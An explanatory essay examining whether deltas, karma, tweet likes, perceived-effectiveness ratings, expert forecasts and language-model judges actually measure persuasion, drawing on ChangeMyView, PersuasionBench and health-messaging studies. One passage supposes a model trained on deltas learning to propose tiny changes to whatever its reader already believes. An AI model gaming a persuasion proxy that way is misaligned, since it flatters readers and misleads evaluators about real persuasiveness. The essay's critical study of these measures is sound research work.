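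The real forum is probably less extreme than the example, since Wei and colleagues found a clearer difference between comments in the same discussion. But as in the example, most of the variation in both signals lies within patterns, which Na and DeDeo's table doesn't show. In their data, more than 98% of comments in every pattern had no delta, and the average scores of the best and worst patterns were only about half a point apart.

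Average karma on this forum could still be a reasonable guide to whether personal stories generally do better than definitions, but it could not show whether the traffic reply was more persuasive than the courts reply.

### How noisy is a delta?

A delta records one person's reaction, so even a perfect measure of persuasiveness would often fail to match it. The comparison so far has nonetheless used the delta as the outcome that karma should match.

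Suppose again that the traffic reply would persuade 20% of posters with this view and the courts reply 10%. If the two outcomes are independent, the traffic reply alone wins a delta 18% of the time (0.2 × 0.9), and the courts reply alone 8% (0.1 × 0.8). A dataset that kept only the cases with one winner would mark the traffic reply as better in 18 out of 26, or 69%. A judge who knew that the traffic reply was twice as persuasive, and so always picked it, would still be marked wrong in the other 31%.

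Karma's estimated 64% to 68% agreement with deltas therefore doesn't establish how well karma tracks persuasiveness. The two calculations are not directly comparable, because the karma estimate uses random comments, many of which should be easy to beat. But they show why a researcher can't treat every disagreement between karma and a delta as a mistake by the voters.

Some deltas are also missing. Dutta and colleagues point out in *Changing Views* that a poster may be persuaded and leave without commenting. Others may give a delta only to the last of several arguments that together persuaded them. Tan and colleagues found that posters were more likely to change their view when more people challenged them, although each additional challenger eventually added less. Posters who gave any deltas gave 1.5 on average, so a reply that helped persuade the poster can easily be labelled a failure.

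The rate of deltas also depends on which comments are counted. In Wei and colleagues' long discussions, 0.5% of all comments received a delta, while *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) gives 10% to 15% as typical for counterarguments.

### Small changes and willing posters

The forum's rules may also favour comments that ask for only a small change of view, because a poster can award a delta for a partial change. More data would not correct this. If the challenger in the traffic example had argued that drivers could mostly choose their own speed but needed a limit near junctions, the poster might have awarded a delta while keeping nearly all of their original view.

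Commenters have a reason to aim for such wins because the forum keeps a leaderboard of deltas. *Persuasive language* calls deltas the "main persuasion capital" for comments there. In *Change My View?*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia labelled replies by rhetorical strategy and tested which strategies predicted a delta. Conceding and compromising had the strongest positive association with deltas, while challenging the poster's assumptions had a negative association. Concessions may really persuade people by making them more willing to listen. They may also reduce how much the poster has to give up. The yes-or-no label can't distinguish between these explanations, and a model trained on deltas could learn to propose tiny changes to whatever its reader already believes.

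The forum requires posters who award a delta to explain why and how their view changed, so researchers could recover some of the missing information from these explanations. They could grade each change as a reversal, a modification or a concession, then check whether karma predicts the larger changes better than the smaller ones.

The posters are also unusual because they accept that they may be wrong, and they have to respond to critics. Tan and colleagues chose the forum partly for this openness, which makes changes of view common enough to study, but they warned that persuasion may work differently where people are less open-minded. An argument that earns deltas on ChangeMyView might not persuade someone who encounters it in an advertisement or a family argument.

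The match between commenter and poster matters as well. *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (2026) found that comments with a delta tended to come from people whose values were already closer to the poster's. Commenters who earned many deltas did not have values closer to those of posters in general, so the result seems to reflect how well the two people's values matched in each conversation. The same text might therefore have failed to persuade a poster with different values, but in a dataset that records only the text and the delta, the text would appear to be the sole cause.

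### Does the challenger's status win deltas?

The delta count beside a challenger's name can affect posters as well as voters. In *Status Biases in Deliberation Online*, Manzoor, Jo and Montgomery (2022) tested this with a randomised experiment on ChangeMyView from December 2020 to March 2021. They hid the delta counts of half of the 19,965 challengers in the experiment, all of whom had already earned at least one delta. They then measured each challenger's persuasion rate, the share of the posts they challenged that earned them a delta.

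| Deltas before the experiment | Challengers | Rate with count visible | Rate with count hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 39 | 844 | 1.4% | 2.6% |
| 40 or more | 229 | 5.7% | 3.3% |

Hiding the count raised the persuasion rate of the middle group by 1.2 percentage points, or 84%, and lowered that of the top group by 2.3 points, or 41%. The reported effects imply that the top group succeeded about four times as often as the middle group when counts were visible, but only about 1.3 times as often when they were hidden. If these estimates are right, much of the difference between the two groups came from displaying the counts rather than from what they wrote.

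The evidence is weaker than the size of the effects suggests. Manzoor and colleagues first divided challengers into seven levels of status, then combined these into three groups after seeing how the results varied, which makes a chance finding more likely. Two of the seven levels each showed a significant effect on its own, but neither effect would remain significant after a standard correction for seven tests. The researchers also assumed that hiding one person's count did not affect others' success, which may be false when several people reply to the same post.

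The experiment showed no clear effect of status for the 18,892 challengers with fewer than ten deltas, or for all challengers taken together. A status bias would therefore leave most challengers unaffected. It could still matter for a dataset of winning arguments, because the 229 challengers in the top group, about 1% of the total, accounted for 28% of the changed views in the experiment. A model trained on those wins might learn to rate the style of well-known users as persuasive even if that style did not help them win. Researchers could reduce the problem by pairing comments from people who had similar delta counts when they wrote them.

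### After the delta

If a delta marks a real change of view, it might also affect what the person does outside the discussion. In *On the Relation between Opinion Change and Information Consumption on Reddit*, Petruzzellis, Bonchi and colleagues (2023) studied about 29,000 people who had posted on social or political subjects. They recorded which of 51 Reddit communities each person joined or left in the following year, then compared posters who had given a delta with those who had not.

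Overall, people who had given a delta were no more likely to join or leave a community than those who had not. Seven communities were exceptions, most of them satirical. People who had given a delta were roughly 20% more likely to leave one of the seven, a forum for Donald Trump supporters, but Reddit restricted and eventually banned that forum, which complicates the result. Posting on ChangeMyView at all was a better predictor of changing communities. Its posters had about 1.5 times the odds of similar users of a general question-and-answer forum.

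This is weak evidence against the delta, because joining and leaving communities is a crude test of whether someone changed their mind. Someone who becomes convinced that speed limits are useful can keep the same interests and loyalties, and has no obvious reason to leave a political forum. Petruzzellis and colleagues also note that their study was observational, so even the exceptions don't show that changing a view caused the change in behaviour.

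Researchers could test this more closely by asking posters about their original opinion again after a month, without reminding them of the delta. Ideally, posters would also have rated their agreement with that opinion before reading any replies. New readers could then see the same arguments in random order, with votes, names and delta counts hidden. Comparing these readers' changes of opinion with each argument's karma would show whether upvoted arguments persuade people other than the original poster.

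## Do likes measure persuasion?

Researchers can compare votes with deltas on ChangeMyView, where users award a delta to a reply that changes their view, but most social networks record likes and have no equivalent of a delta. PersuasionBench, a test of how persuasive language models are, takes its labels from likes on company tweets. Models trained on those labels predict quite well which tweets an audience will like, but there is little evidence that the same tweets change anyone's mind.

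*Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Singh, Singla and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark and PersuasionArena, a contest in which models rewrite tweets to make them more persuasive. The paper defines the task as moving content from one "behavioral outcome" to another, such as from few likes to many, while the sender, audience and time stay the same. Views, clicks and spending would also count as outcomes, but the tweet data contains only likes. The paper calls the tweet with more likes in each pair the more persuasive one.

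### Building the pairs

The team collected about 180 million tweets from business accounts. They removed replies, tweets from before 2015, and tweets with fewer than five words or four likes. They also dropped accounts that posted more than ten times a day or linked to news in more than 20% of their tweets. That left 3.9 million tweets from 2,245 accounts. They then paired tweets that the same account had posted within 45 days of each other and that had similar meanings but like counts at least 40 percentile points apart. This produced about 1.58 million pairs.

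One pair of tweets comes from a Dell account in India, which advertised its products for remote work at 11:30 on two consecutive days in December 2020. On the first day it told employers to give staff equipment that met their needs, and the tweet got 8 likes. On the second it told them to protect staff at home as if they were in the office, and the tweet got 362 likes.

### What the pairing leaves in

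Comparing tweets from one account stops a famous brand from winning just because it has more followers, and the 45-day limit does the same for later tweets from an account that has grown. In the 2025 version of the paper, Singh and colleagues also checked the hour and day of posting, which explained 11% of the variation in likes in the raw data and 1.3% after filtering. They concluded that content quality was the main driver, but that doesn't follow, because the remaining 98.7% includes everything else that affects likes, such as paid promotion, sharing by large accounts and luck.

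If one viewer in 100 liked each Dell tweet, 800 people saw the first and 36,200 saw the second. Promotion or a share by a large account could produce that difference even if the tweets were equally appealing. The team collected total likes but not views, so they can't rule this out.

Choosing pairs with similar text and a large gap in likes may even make the problem worse. The more alike two tweets are, the less of the gap their wording can explain. Suppose better wording can at most double a tweet's likes, while a share by a large account multiplies them by 20. Every pair with a tenfold gap would then contain exactly one shared tweet. If large accounts shared tweets regardless of wording, the better-worded tweet would have more likes in only half of those pairs.

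Some pairs also differ in subject. Greenpeace's New Zealand account got 14 likes for a tweet celebrating a win for the oceans, with a hashtag about banning plastic bags. Eighteen days later, its tweet celebrating a win on seabed mining got 356. The second tweet was livelier, but followers may have cared more about the news. The team had GPT-4o check 2,000 pairs, and it confidently classified 88.3% as factually consistent, so differences like this probably affect a minority of pairs.

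A more basic problem is that likes can come from followers who already agree. Suppose a road-safety charity tweets the argument from the traffic reply and gets 400 likes from people who already support speed limits. A week later it tweets the argument from the courts reply and gets 40 likes, but three drivers who opposed speed limits change their minds. PersuasionBench would label the first tweet as more persuasive. Unlike the error from a lucky share, this error would not average out over many pairs if supporters consistently preferred one style of argument.

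### Predicting likes

In one test, a model compares the two tweets in a pair and predicts which got more likes. In another, it rewrites the less-liked tweet, and a judge model called the Oracle compares the result with other versions. The team tested several models from 2024 and earlier, including a 13-billion-parameter version of the open model Vicuna that they had fine-tuned on tweets and their like counts.

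| Competitor | Correct picks, no examples | Correct picks, 5 or 10 examples | Oracle rating for rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better-liked original tweet | – | – | 1357 |
| Fine-tuned Vicuna | 80.9% | – | 1293 |
| GPT-4o | 57.1% | 62.1% | 1251 |
| GPT-4 | 53.1% | 56.2% | 1213 |
| Llama 3 70B | 51.3% | 54.3% | 1187 |
| GPT-3.5 | 44.1% | 51.5% | 1092 |
| Less-liked original tweet | – | – | 979 |
| Vicuna before fine-tuning | 40.1% | 50.1% | 877 |

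Guessing would be right 50% of the time. GPT-4o, given no examples, did only slightly better, while the much smaller fine-tuned model was right about 80% of the time. The fine-tuned model was also right on 77.3% of pairs from brands it had never seen, so it had not just memorised which products were popular.

This is good evidence that likes depend partly on content. If luck alone had decided a share f of the pairs, no model's expected score could exceed 1 − f/2, so a score of 77.3% implies that luck decided at most about 45% of them. But content includes the product, the news and any prize on offer, as well as persuasive wording. One pair of Best Buy Canada tweets, for example, is about winning a monitor. In the largest group, about 701,000 pairs, the images can differ too.

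The team also trained a model on reversed labels, so that it learned to pick the tweet with fewer likes. Its accuracy on the true labels fell to 38%, below chance. The model mostly learned to follow the labels it was given, although its earlier training partly counteracted them.

### The Oracle judge

The rewritten tweets have no likes, so the Oracle estimates which version would do better. It is another 13-billion-parameter model, which the team trained on likes from the whole dataset, including the test tweets. Its choices are converted into Elo ratings, which come from chess and work like the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale. A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, so the fine-tuned Vicuna's 42-point lead over GPT-4o means the Oracle should pick Vicuna's rewrite about 56% of the time.

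According to the 2025 abstract, GPT-4o loses only 36% of the time to "the best human persuader". The introduction to the same paper reverses this, giving the human a 64% chance of winning. The ratings support the introduction, since the human side's 106-point lead gives it about a 65% chance of winning. However, the human side in these contests was the better-liked tweet from each pair, not a human player.

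Singh and colleagues say they included the test data to get a judge that worked under ideal conditions. This makes some sense, because a judge trained on data about how the original tweets performed should place them more accurately. Even so, the Oracle picked the better-liked tweet in only about 82% of the randomly sampled test pairs, which were part of its training data, and it had no data on how the rewrites performed.

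Even a perfect Oracle could not show that likes measure persuasion, because it learned to predict only likes. Suppose followers like any tweet that mentions a prize, but prizes make nobody more willing to buy the product. The fine-tuned model would learn to mention prizes, the Oracle would learn to score those tweets higher, and the model's rating would rise even though its tweets persuaded nobody.

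The two models may also share mistakes. In the 2025 version, both started as Vicuna and learned from overlapping data with similar training methods. If both wrongly learned that short tweets get more likes, the Oracle would favour the fine-tuned model's short rewrites over GPT-4o's longer ones, even if real users liked them equally. The fine-tuned model's lead over GPT-4o is therefore weaker evidence than its accuracy at picking between real tweets.

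In one example, Greenpeace had posted photos that it said might convince people about climate change. The trained model rewrote this as "WATCH. But do not WAIT." with a climate hashtag. Someone who already worries about the climate might well prefer the rewrite, but it no longer addresses people who have doubts.

### Checks against other data

The 2025 paper raises the question of why it calls its study persuasion and not engagement prediction. It answers that the skills transfer to other persuasion tasks, and it offers several checks.

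The first check used a company's app that wrote social media captions for its users, who could upvote or downvote each draft. Given five examples, the best fine-tuned model predicted these votes with 63% accuracy, versus 49% for the original Vicuna and 65% for GPT-4o. Singh and colleagues describe the voters as judging what was persuasive for themselves. But the users had asked for captions to post to other people, so a vote mainly recorded whether they liked the draft. The votes are another measure of crowd approval, so predicting them can't show that approval measures persuasion.

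A test on company blog posts has a similar problem, because it used views and reading time. It also sorted posts into low (30%), medium (50%) and high (20%) groups. If the test posts kept those proportions, always answering "medium" would be right half the time. The best model's accuracy for reading time was 50.9%.

The more relevant check used data from Anthropic, which had recorded people's views on a claim before and after they read an argument about it. The researchers gave each model a participant's initial rating and the argument, then asked it to predict the final rating on a seven-point scale.

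| Model | Rank correlation with final ratings |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.51 |
| Fine-tuned Vicuna | 0.47 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.30 |
| GPT-4 | 0.23 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.14 |
| Vicuna before fine-tuning | 0.07 |

Training on likes seems to have helped Vicuna a great deal. But a model can predict final ratings well without predicting who will be persuaded, because people who favour a claim at the start usually still favour it at the end. Suppose five readers begin at 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6, and finish at 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7. A program that repeated their initial ratings would put them in the correct order and score a perfect 1, even though it predicted neither change.

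The paper doesn't report how well initial ratings alone would do. The original Vicuna scored so low that it may have made little use of them, in which case fine-tuning might simply have taught it to handle the prompt better. The researchers could have tested this by comparing predicted changes with actual changes. The reported significance levels are also puzzling. If they are ordinary p-values, the fine-tuned model's result implies about 24 participants and the original Vicuna's more than 600.

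Even a fair version of this test would show only that a model trained on likes had learned something about opinion change, not that better-liked texts change more opinions. To test that, researchers would need to take many pairs of tweets, show each tweet in a pair to a different group of randomly chosen readers, and measure the readers' views before and after.

Singh and colleagues also report a rank correlation of 0.69 between PersuasionArena's ordering of models and the models' orderings on the other tasks. They add that GPT-4o beats GPT-4, which beats GPT-3.5, as they would expect from OpenAI's own tests using ChangeMyView. But three models would fall into this order by chance one time in six, and almost any test of general ability would probably rank them the same way.

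General ability can make persuasion tests agree even when they have little else in common. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine automated persuasion tests on fifteen models and found eight of the tests reliable. In five of those eight, the model rankings correlated between 0.58 and 0.90 with scores for general knowledge, reasoning and following instructions. The rankings from two tests, one about subjective claims and one about eating less meat, correlated with each other at 0.56, but at −0.01 after the researchers adjusted for general ability. General ability could also explain why PersuasionArena, which was not among the nine tests, agrees with other tasks.

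### The case for likes

The main argument for using likes is practical. Singh and colleagues point out that belief-change studies are expensive and cover only a few topics, models and participants. What persuades people also varies with the sender, audience, channel and time, so researchers would have to keep repeating the studies. Likes are already available for millions of messages that real senders posted to real audiences.

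These are fair criticisms of belief-change studies. Someone paid to read an argument in a survey may respond differently from a customer who sees it on their phone. But PersuasionBench doesn't solve this problem. Its data doesn't identify who liked a tweet, and the paper lists the effect of different audiences among the things it didn't study. Belief-change studies are expensive, which is a reason to look for a proxy, but the proxy still needs to be checked. A belief-change study of a few hundred tweet pairs could do that without replacing the larger dataset.

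Another defence is that a like is a behaviour, and persuasion often aims to change behaviour. The paper introduces its task with an experiment in which people asked to use a photocopier. When they gave a reason, even an empty one, compliance rose from 60% to 93%. That experiment measured the outcome the speaker wanted. Likes are an equally direct measure if a company wants likes, but only a proxy if it wants people to buy a laptop or support a mining ban.

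The team analysed more than 1,000 advertisements from a large company and found only weak correlations, from 0.04 to 0.21, between an ad's budget and measures such as clicks and cost per purchase. They took this as a sign that even experts struggle to predict what will persuade others, although companies set budgets for many reasons. Purchase data could also have shown whether better-liked messages sell more, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

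### How later work treats the benchmark

Research since 2024 has continued to use belief change. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, reports that studies treat a shift in attitude as strong evidence of persuasion. *Persuasion Index* (2026) takes its labels from Anthropic's data, counting an argument as persuasive if a reader's rating rose by more than one point. That dataset has only 3,882 arguments, compared with PersuasionBench's 1.58 million pairs, but each label records a change in someone's stated view.

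Dementaviciute and colleagues excluded tournaments from their comparison because a model's result depends on which other models take part. That objection also applies to PersuasionArena's Elo ratings. The tests that Dementaviciute and colleagues did include agreed only weakly, with an average rank correlation of 0.25 among the eight reliable ones, so a high score on one is little evidence of how persuasive a model is elsewhere.

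*Ψ-Bench* (2026), a test of persuasive dialogue, cites Singh and colleagues' work and Anthropic's study as examples of "training reward models to score arguments". From that description, a reader could easily assume that both sets of scores came from people judging arguments, but Singh and colleagues' scores came from likes on company tweets.

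## Can raters tell which message will persuade?

People who like or upvote a message aren't answering any particular question, so researchers studying persuasion often ask people directly to rate how persuasive a message is. Health campaigns commonly choose advertisements this way, and OpenAI's ChangeMyView test relies on similar ratings of its models' arguments. People who rate a message highly tend to hold the view it argues for. But when researchers compare two messages, the higher-rated one is more persuasive only slightly more often than chance would predict.

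Communication researchers call these ratings perceived effectiveness. Actual effectiveness is how far a message changes attitudes, intentions or behaviour. Ratings are popular because one group of people can rate 30 draft ads in a single survey. Measuring actual effectiveness usually takes a separate group for each ad and, for outcomes such as quitting smoking, weeks of follow-up.

### Correlations across people

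Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007), in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, complained that researchers had assumed people's ratings of a message's effectiveness were valid without demonstrating it. They pooled 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between these ratings and people's attitudes. This figure is corrected for unreliable questionnaires, so the correlations in the original data were lower. Dillard and colleagues concluded that ratings are useful for testing drafts. Noar and colleagues later pooled six studies that followed people after they had rated anti-smoking messages. The ratings correlated at 0.26 with intentions to quit and 0.20 with quitting behaviour.

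Daniel O'Keefe, another communication researcher, objected that these correlations compare people rather than messages. They are positive if the people who gave higher ratings also had more favourable attitudes, but a campaign needs to know whether the ad with the higher average rating will also have the larger average effect.

The first kind of correlation can't answer the second question, because it measures whether people who score high on one scale also score high on the other, not how the messages' averages compare. Suppose eight people each read one of the two speed-limit replies, rate its persuasiveness from 0 to 10, and state their support for speed limits on the same scale before and after reading it. Each row of the table describes two readers who began with the same level of support and read different replies. The numbers are invented.

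| Support before | Courts reply: rating | Courts reply: support after | Traffic reply: rating | Traffic reply: support after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| 8 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| **Average: 5** | **6** | **5** | **5** | **6** |

Across the eight readers, ratings and final support have a correlation of 0.90, but choosing the reply with the higher average rating would mean choosing the less persuasive one. The courts reply was rated higher but changed nobody's mind, while the traffic reply raised every reader's support by one point.

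The correlation is high because readers who already supported speed limits gave higher ratings to whichever reply they read. If the researcher compared ratings with the change in support instead, the correlation would be −0.22.

O'Keefe suspected that real ratings work in much the same way and reveal more about people than about messages. A smoker who has already set a date to quit will probably find an anti-smoking ad convincing and try to quit, even if the ad has no effect. A committed smoker may dismiss the same ad and keep smoking. Several studies fit this explanation. In one, daily smokers rated warning labels as less effective than occasional smokers did. In another, people who had already received the HPV vaccine gave higher ratings to messages promoting it.

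### How often the higher-rated message wins

Campaigns need to know whether the message with the higher rating also persuades more. O'Keefe checked this in a 2018 review of studies that had both ratings and outcomes for at least two messages. The higher-rated message persuaded more in 58% of 151 pairs, which was not significantly different from chance. He also ranked the messages within each study by rating and by effect. Across 35 studies, the average correlation between the two rankings was −0.05, or practically zero.

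The 58% is imprecise because it comes from only 151 pairs. If the pairs were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 50% to 66%, so ratings could be anywhere from no better than chance to moderately informative.

To interpret that range, it helps to know how often ratings would pick the right message if the correlation of 0.41 did hold across messages. Assume that average ratings and actual effects follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r. Take two messages at random and subtract one's scores from the other's. The difference in ratings and the difference in effects also have correlation r, and the ratings are right when both differences have the same sign. The probability of that is:

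P(correct) = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The formula comes from geometry. Once both differences are on the same scale, the difference between two messages' effects equals r times the difference in their ratings plus independent noise. On a plot of the rating differences against the noise, scaled to have equal spread, the points scatter evenly around the centre. The higher-rated message is the less persuasive one for points inside two opposite wedges, each with an angle of arccos(r). For r = 0.41, each wedge is about 66 degrees wide, so together they cover 37% of the circle, and the ratings are right in the other 63%.

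| Correlation across messages | Pairs that ratings get right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 58% |
| 0.41 | 63% |
| 0.60 | 70% |
| 0.80 | 80% |
| 0.95 | 90% |

Even if ratings and persuasiveness correlated at 0.41 across messages, raters would pick the less persuasive of two messages more than a third of the time. O'Keefe's 58% accuracy on pairs corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25, though his data can't rule out 0.41. The average correlation of −0.05 is lower still. The 58% and −0.05 results may differ because they weight studies differently, since a study of ten messages can supply 45 pairs but only one correlation.

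The 58% probably understates the raters' accuracy a little, because the studies measured actual effectiveness with error. Suppose one message is better than another by a tenth of a standard deviation, and a study shows each to a different group of 200 people. The worse message would come out ahead by chance about 16% of the time, so a perfect judge would score only 84%. If every pair were like this, raters who scored 58% would have picked the truly better message 62% of the time.

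Messages often differ only slightly in persuasiveness. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that persuaders face, such as whether to tell a story or whether to stress gains or losses. The options did differ on average, but choosing one over another made little difference. Such small differences make the better message harder to identify, but they also mean that a wrong choice often reduces persuasion only slightly.

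Ratings that only weakly predict persuasiveness can still help a campaign choose among many drafts. If ratings and persuasive effects had a correlation of 0.41 across messages, the top-rated of ten messages would be, on average, 0.63 standard deviations more effective than a typical one, while the most effective of the ten would be 1.54 above. Choosing by survey would therefore get the campaign about 41% of the possible gain. If the messages hardly differ in effect, even the full gain is small.

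People can rate a message as more persuasive without it being more effective. In *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, participants in two pretests each rated many short messages, and several messages scored significantly higher for persuasiveness than a control message. The researchers then tested four messages on separate groups. All four raised intentions to follow public health guidelines compared with seeing no message, but across three studies, none consistently did better than a standard public health message. One that appealed to reciprocity seemed to work at first, then failed in a nearly identical study about two weeks later.

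This may be partly because someone who rates many messages in a row can notice differences in wording that don't affect someone who reads only one.

Campaigns can avoid this problem without measuring behaviour. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* compared results within 317 studies and found that messages' relative effectiveness was very similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. A campaign could therefore show each draft to a different group and compare the groups' attitudes afterwards. This needs more participants than a rating survey, but it measures each draft's effect on readers without asking them to judge it.

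### Asking readers about themselves

Defenders of ratings have argued that a favourable judgement helps to cause persuasion. In *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* (2007), Dillard and colleagues compared two explanations for the correlation between such judgements and persuasion. Readers might find an ad convincing and change their minds as a result, or they might change their minds first and infer that the ad was convincing. The first explanation was a better fit for four data sets with a total of 783 participants, and for an experiment with 119 participants and two public service announcements.

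If that is right, ratings are more than a by-product of persuasion. But the four data sets recorded ratings and attitudes at the same time, so readers' earlier views could have influenced both. The causal claim also concerns what happens within each reader, so an ad could still have a larger effect than one readers rate more highly if it persuades them in ways they don't notice or give it credit for. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* notes that positive views of a message and persuasion often go together, but that improving people's view of a message doesn't necessarily change their attitudes.

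Another defence is that some rating questions work better than others. Baig, Noar and colleagues (2020) distinguished between two kinds of judgement in *Incremental criterion validity of message perceptions and effects perceptions*. Message perceptions are about the message itself, such as "This message is convincing" or "This message grabbed my attention". Effects perceptions are about its influence on the reader, such as "This message discourages me from wanting to smoke".

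Their data came from 703 smokers in the San Francisco Bay Area. For three weeks, researchers put messages on the sides of the smokers' cigarette packs, either about harmful chemicals in smoke or, for a control group, about littering. In the final survey, smokers who gave high ratings of one kind usually gave high ratings of the other (the correlation was 0.82). But when Baig and colleagues put both kinds into the same statistical model, message perceptions were associated with how much attention smokers paid to the labels, while effects perceptions were associated with intending to quit, stubbing out a cigarette early, forgoing one, and trying to quit for at least a day.

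In AI datasets, votes and paid ratings of arguments mostly resemble message perceptions. A rater who calls the traffic reply convincing is describing the reply. To report its effect, they would have to say it made them less willing to let drivers choose their own speed.

O'Keefe's objection still applies to the smoking study. Baig and colleagues took the ratings and the behaviour from the same survey and compared people with one another. A smoker who was already cutting down could easily agree that the label discouraged them from smoking.

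A later trial addresses part of that problem. In *Examining the longitudinal relationship between perceived and actual message effectiveness*, Ma, Gottfredson and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 1,514 American adolescents to watch either ads from a vaping prevention campaign or control videos. They watched three videos at each of three visits over three weeks and completed a final survey at a fourth visit. The ads received higher ratings than the control videos at the first visit, and the adolescents who had seen the ads were less susceptible to vaping at the final visit. In the statistical model, effects perceptions accounted for all of the ads' influence on susceptibility, while message perceptions accounted for only a small part.

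Because the adolescents were randomly assigned to videos, their earlier views can't explain why the ads did better on both measures. The trial therefore compared the messages themselves, and the higher-rated messages were also more persuasive, but this was an easy comparison. Campaign staff rarely need help choosing between a finished prevention ad and a control video, and the trial doesn't establish that ratings can separate two good ads. The finding about effects perceptions also relies on an assumption that random assignment can't guarantee, namely that nothing else made some adolescents both rate the ads highly and become less susceptible.

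Ratings also depend on who gives them and on whose behalf. *Interpreting Perceived Effectiveness* reports a study in which 195 people saw messages encouraging screening for colorectal cancer. People under 50, who were not the target audience, rated the messages too low. Ratings were too high when the question concerned a more abstract audience. A bias of the same size for every message wouldn't change their order, but it would distort a comparison if different groups rated different messages. Paid raters of political arguments are often outside the target audience and judging for an abstract one, since they may not hold the view under attack and have to imagine someone who does.

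### Experts

Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, tested whether people who write persuasive messages for a living judge them better than the public does. They first measured how far each of 172 messages about 21 political issues changed opinion, using a survey experiment with 67,215 observations. Then they asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 members of the public to predict the results.

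Practitioners and members of the public both did barely better than chance at predicting which messages would persuade. Practitioners seemed slightly better, but most of that advantage disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the public's tendency to overestimate how much messages change opinion in general. Highly experienced practitioners and self-described experts on an issue did no better.

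This is strong evidence against relying on raters' intuition, because it covers many messages and compares each prediction with a measured effect. It also suggests that hiring more qualified annotators wouldn't fix a persuasion dataset.

One study of health messages is more favourable to experts. *Politicizing mask-wearing* had 1,034 academics, behavioural science practitioners and laypeople forecast how well seven messages would encourage Republicans and Democrats to wear masks, compared with a baseline message. The forecasts correlated with the results, and the academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople. All three groups overestimated the effects.

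The two studies may conflict less than they seem to, because a forecaster can predict the size of effects accurately and still rank them wrongly. Suppose three messages raise support by 1, 2 and 3 points. A cautious expert predicts 3, 2 and 1, and an optimistic layperson predicts 11, 12 and 13. The expert's average error is 1.3 points and the layperson's is 10, but only the layperson ranks the messages correctly. If experts' main advantage is that they expect small effects, they can make better forecasts without being better at ranking messages, and only the ranking matters for preference pairs.

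### Language models as judges

Researchers increasingly use language models to judge arguments because a model can compare thousands of pairs quickly and cheaply. How well this works depends on what researchers check the judgements against.

In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) collected 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView. Both replies in a pair responded directly to the same post, but only one had received a delta. Eight models read each reply separately, played the part of the original poster, and decided whether it had changed their view. The researchers used Cohen's kappa to measure how well these decisions agreed with the deltas, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5.

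Half of the replies had won a delta, so a model that guessed would be right half the time however often it said yes. That makes kappa easy to convert into accuracy:

accuracy = (1 + kappa)/2

The models were right about 54% to 59% of the time, but they made different kinds of mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of the replies, including most of those that had failed with the real poster. GLM-4.7 accepted about a third and rejected most of the successful ones.

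The models' decisions also depended on the instructions. When Chen and colleagues asked the models to predict the poster's reaction as outside observers, all eight accepted fewer replies. Gemini's acceptance rate fell from about 80% to about 20%, but its overall error rate rose only from 45.6% to 46.8%. Gemini was poor at telling the two kinds of reply apart under both prompts, but a researcher who used only one might conclude that it was easily persuaded or that it was stubborn, depending on the prompt.

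Some of the errors were systematic. Posters were more likely to give deltas to replies that used different words from their post, while the models preferred replies that stayed close to it. Posters responded to confident language, which had no clear effect on the models. Posters and models both favoured longer replies and replies with links. The models also agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with the posters, so a vote among several models would preserve many of their shared mistakes.

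Results are only slightly better for choosing between two replies than for deciding whether a single reply worked, although choosing should be easier. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 807 pairs of replies from the same forum. Models given both replies together tended to choose the second regardless of content, so the researchers had each model score the replies separately from 1 to 10 and compared the scores.

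| What the model had to do | Delta winner scored higher |
|---|---|
| Score the reply alone | 53.8–56.7% |
| Score the reply after reading the original post | 59.0–62.0% |
| Score six persuasion strategies, with a trained classifier combining the scores | 61.3–64.5% |

Every model did better when it was given the original post, as expected if persuasion depends on the person as well as the text. The best result did not exceed the 65.1% that Tan and colleagues' much simpler model achieved in 2016. That model was trained on thousands of deltas, which may help more than general ability.

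Deltas are noisy, so even a perfect judge of persuasiveness would score well below 100% on these tests. But noise in the deltas can't explain the systematic differences from posters' choices. Newer models may do better, since GPT-5.5 had the highest kappa of the eight.

Models look considerably better when researchers compare their judgments with people's opinions of an argument. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues, 2026), a paper on controlling how models plan and write, used GPT-5-mini to judge pairs of AI-written arguments for banning single-use plastics. 288 online participants each judged ten pairs from a set of 50 and could not call a tie. GPT-5-mini agreed with the majority 72.0% of the time, while any two participants agreed with each other only 56.0% of the time.

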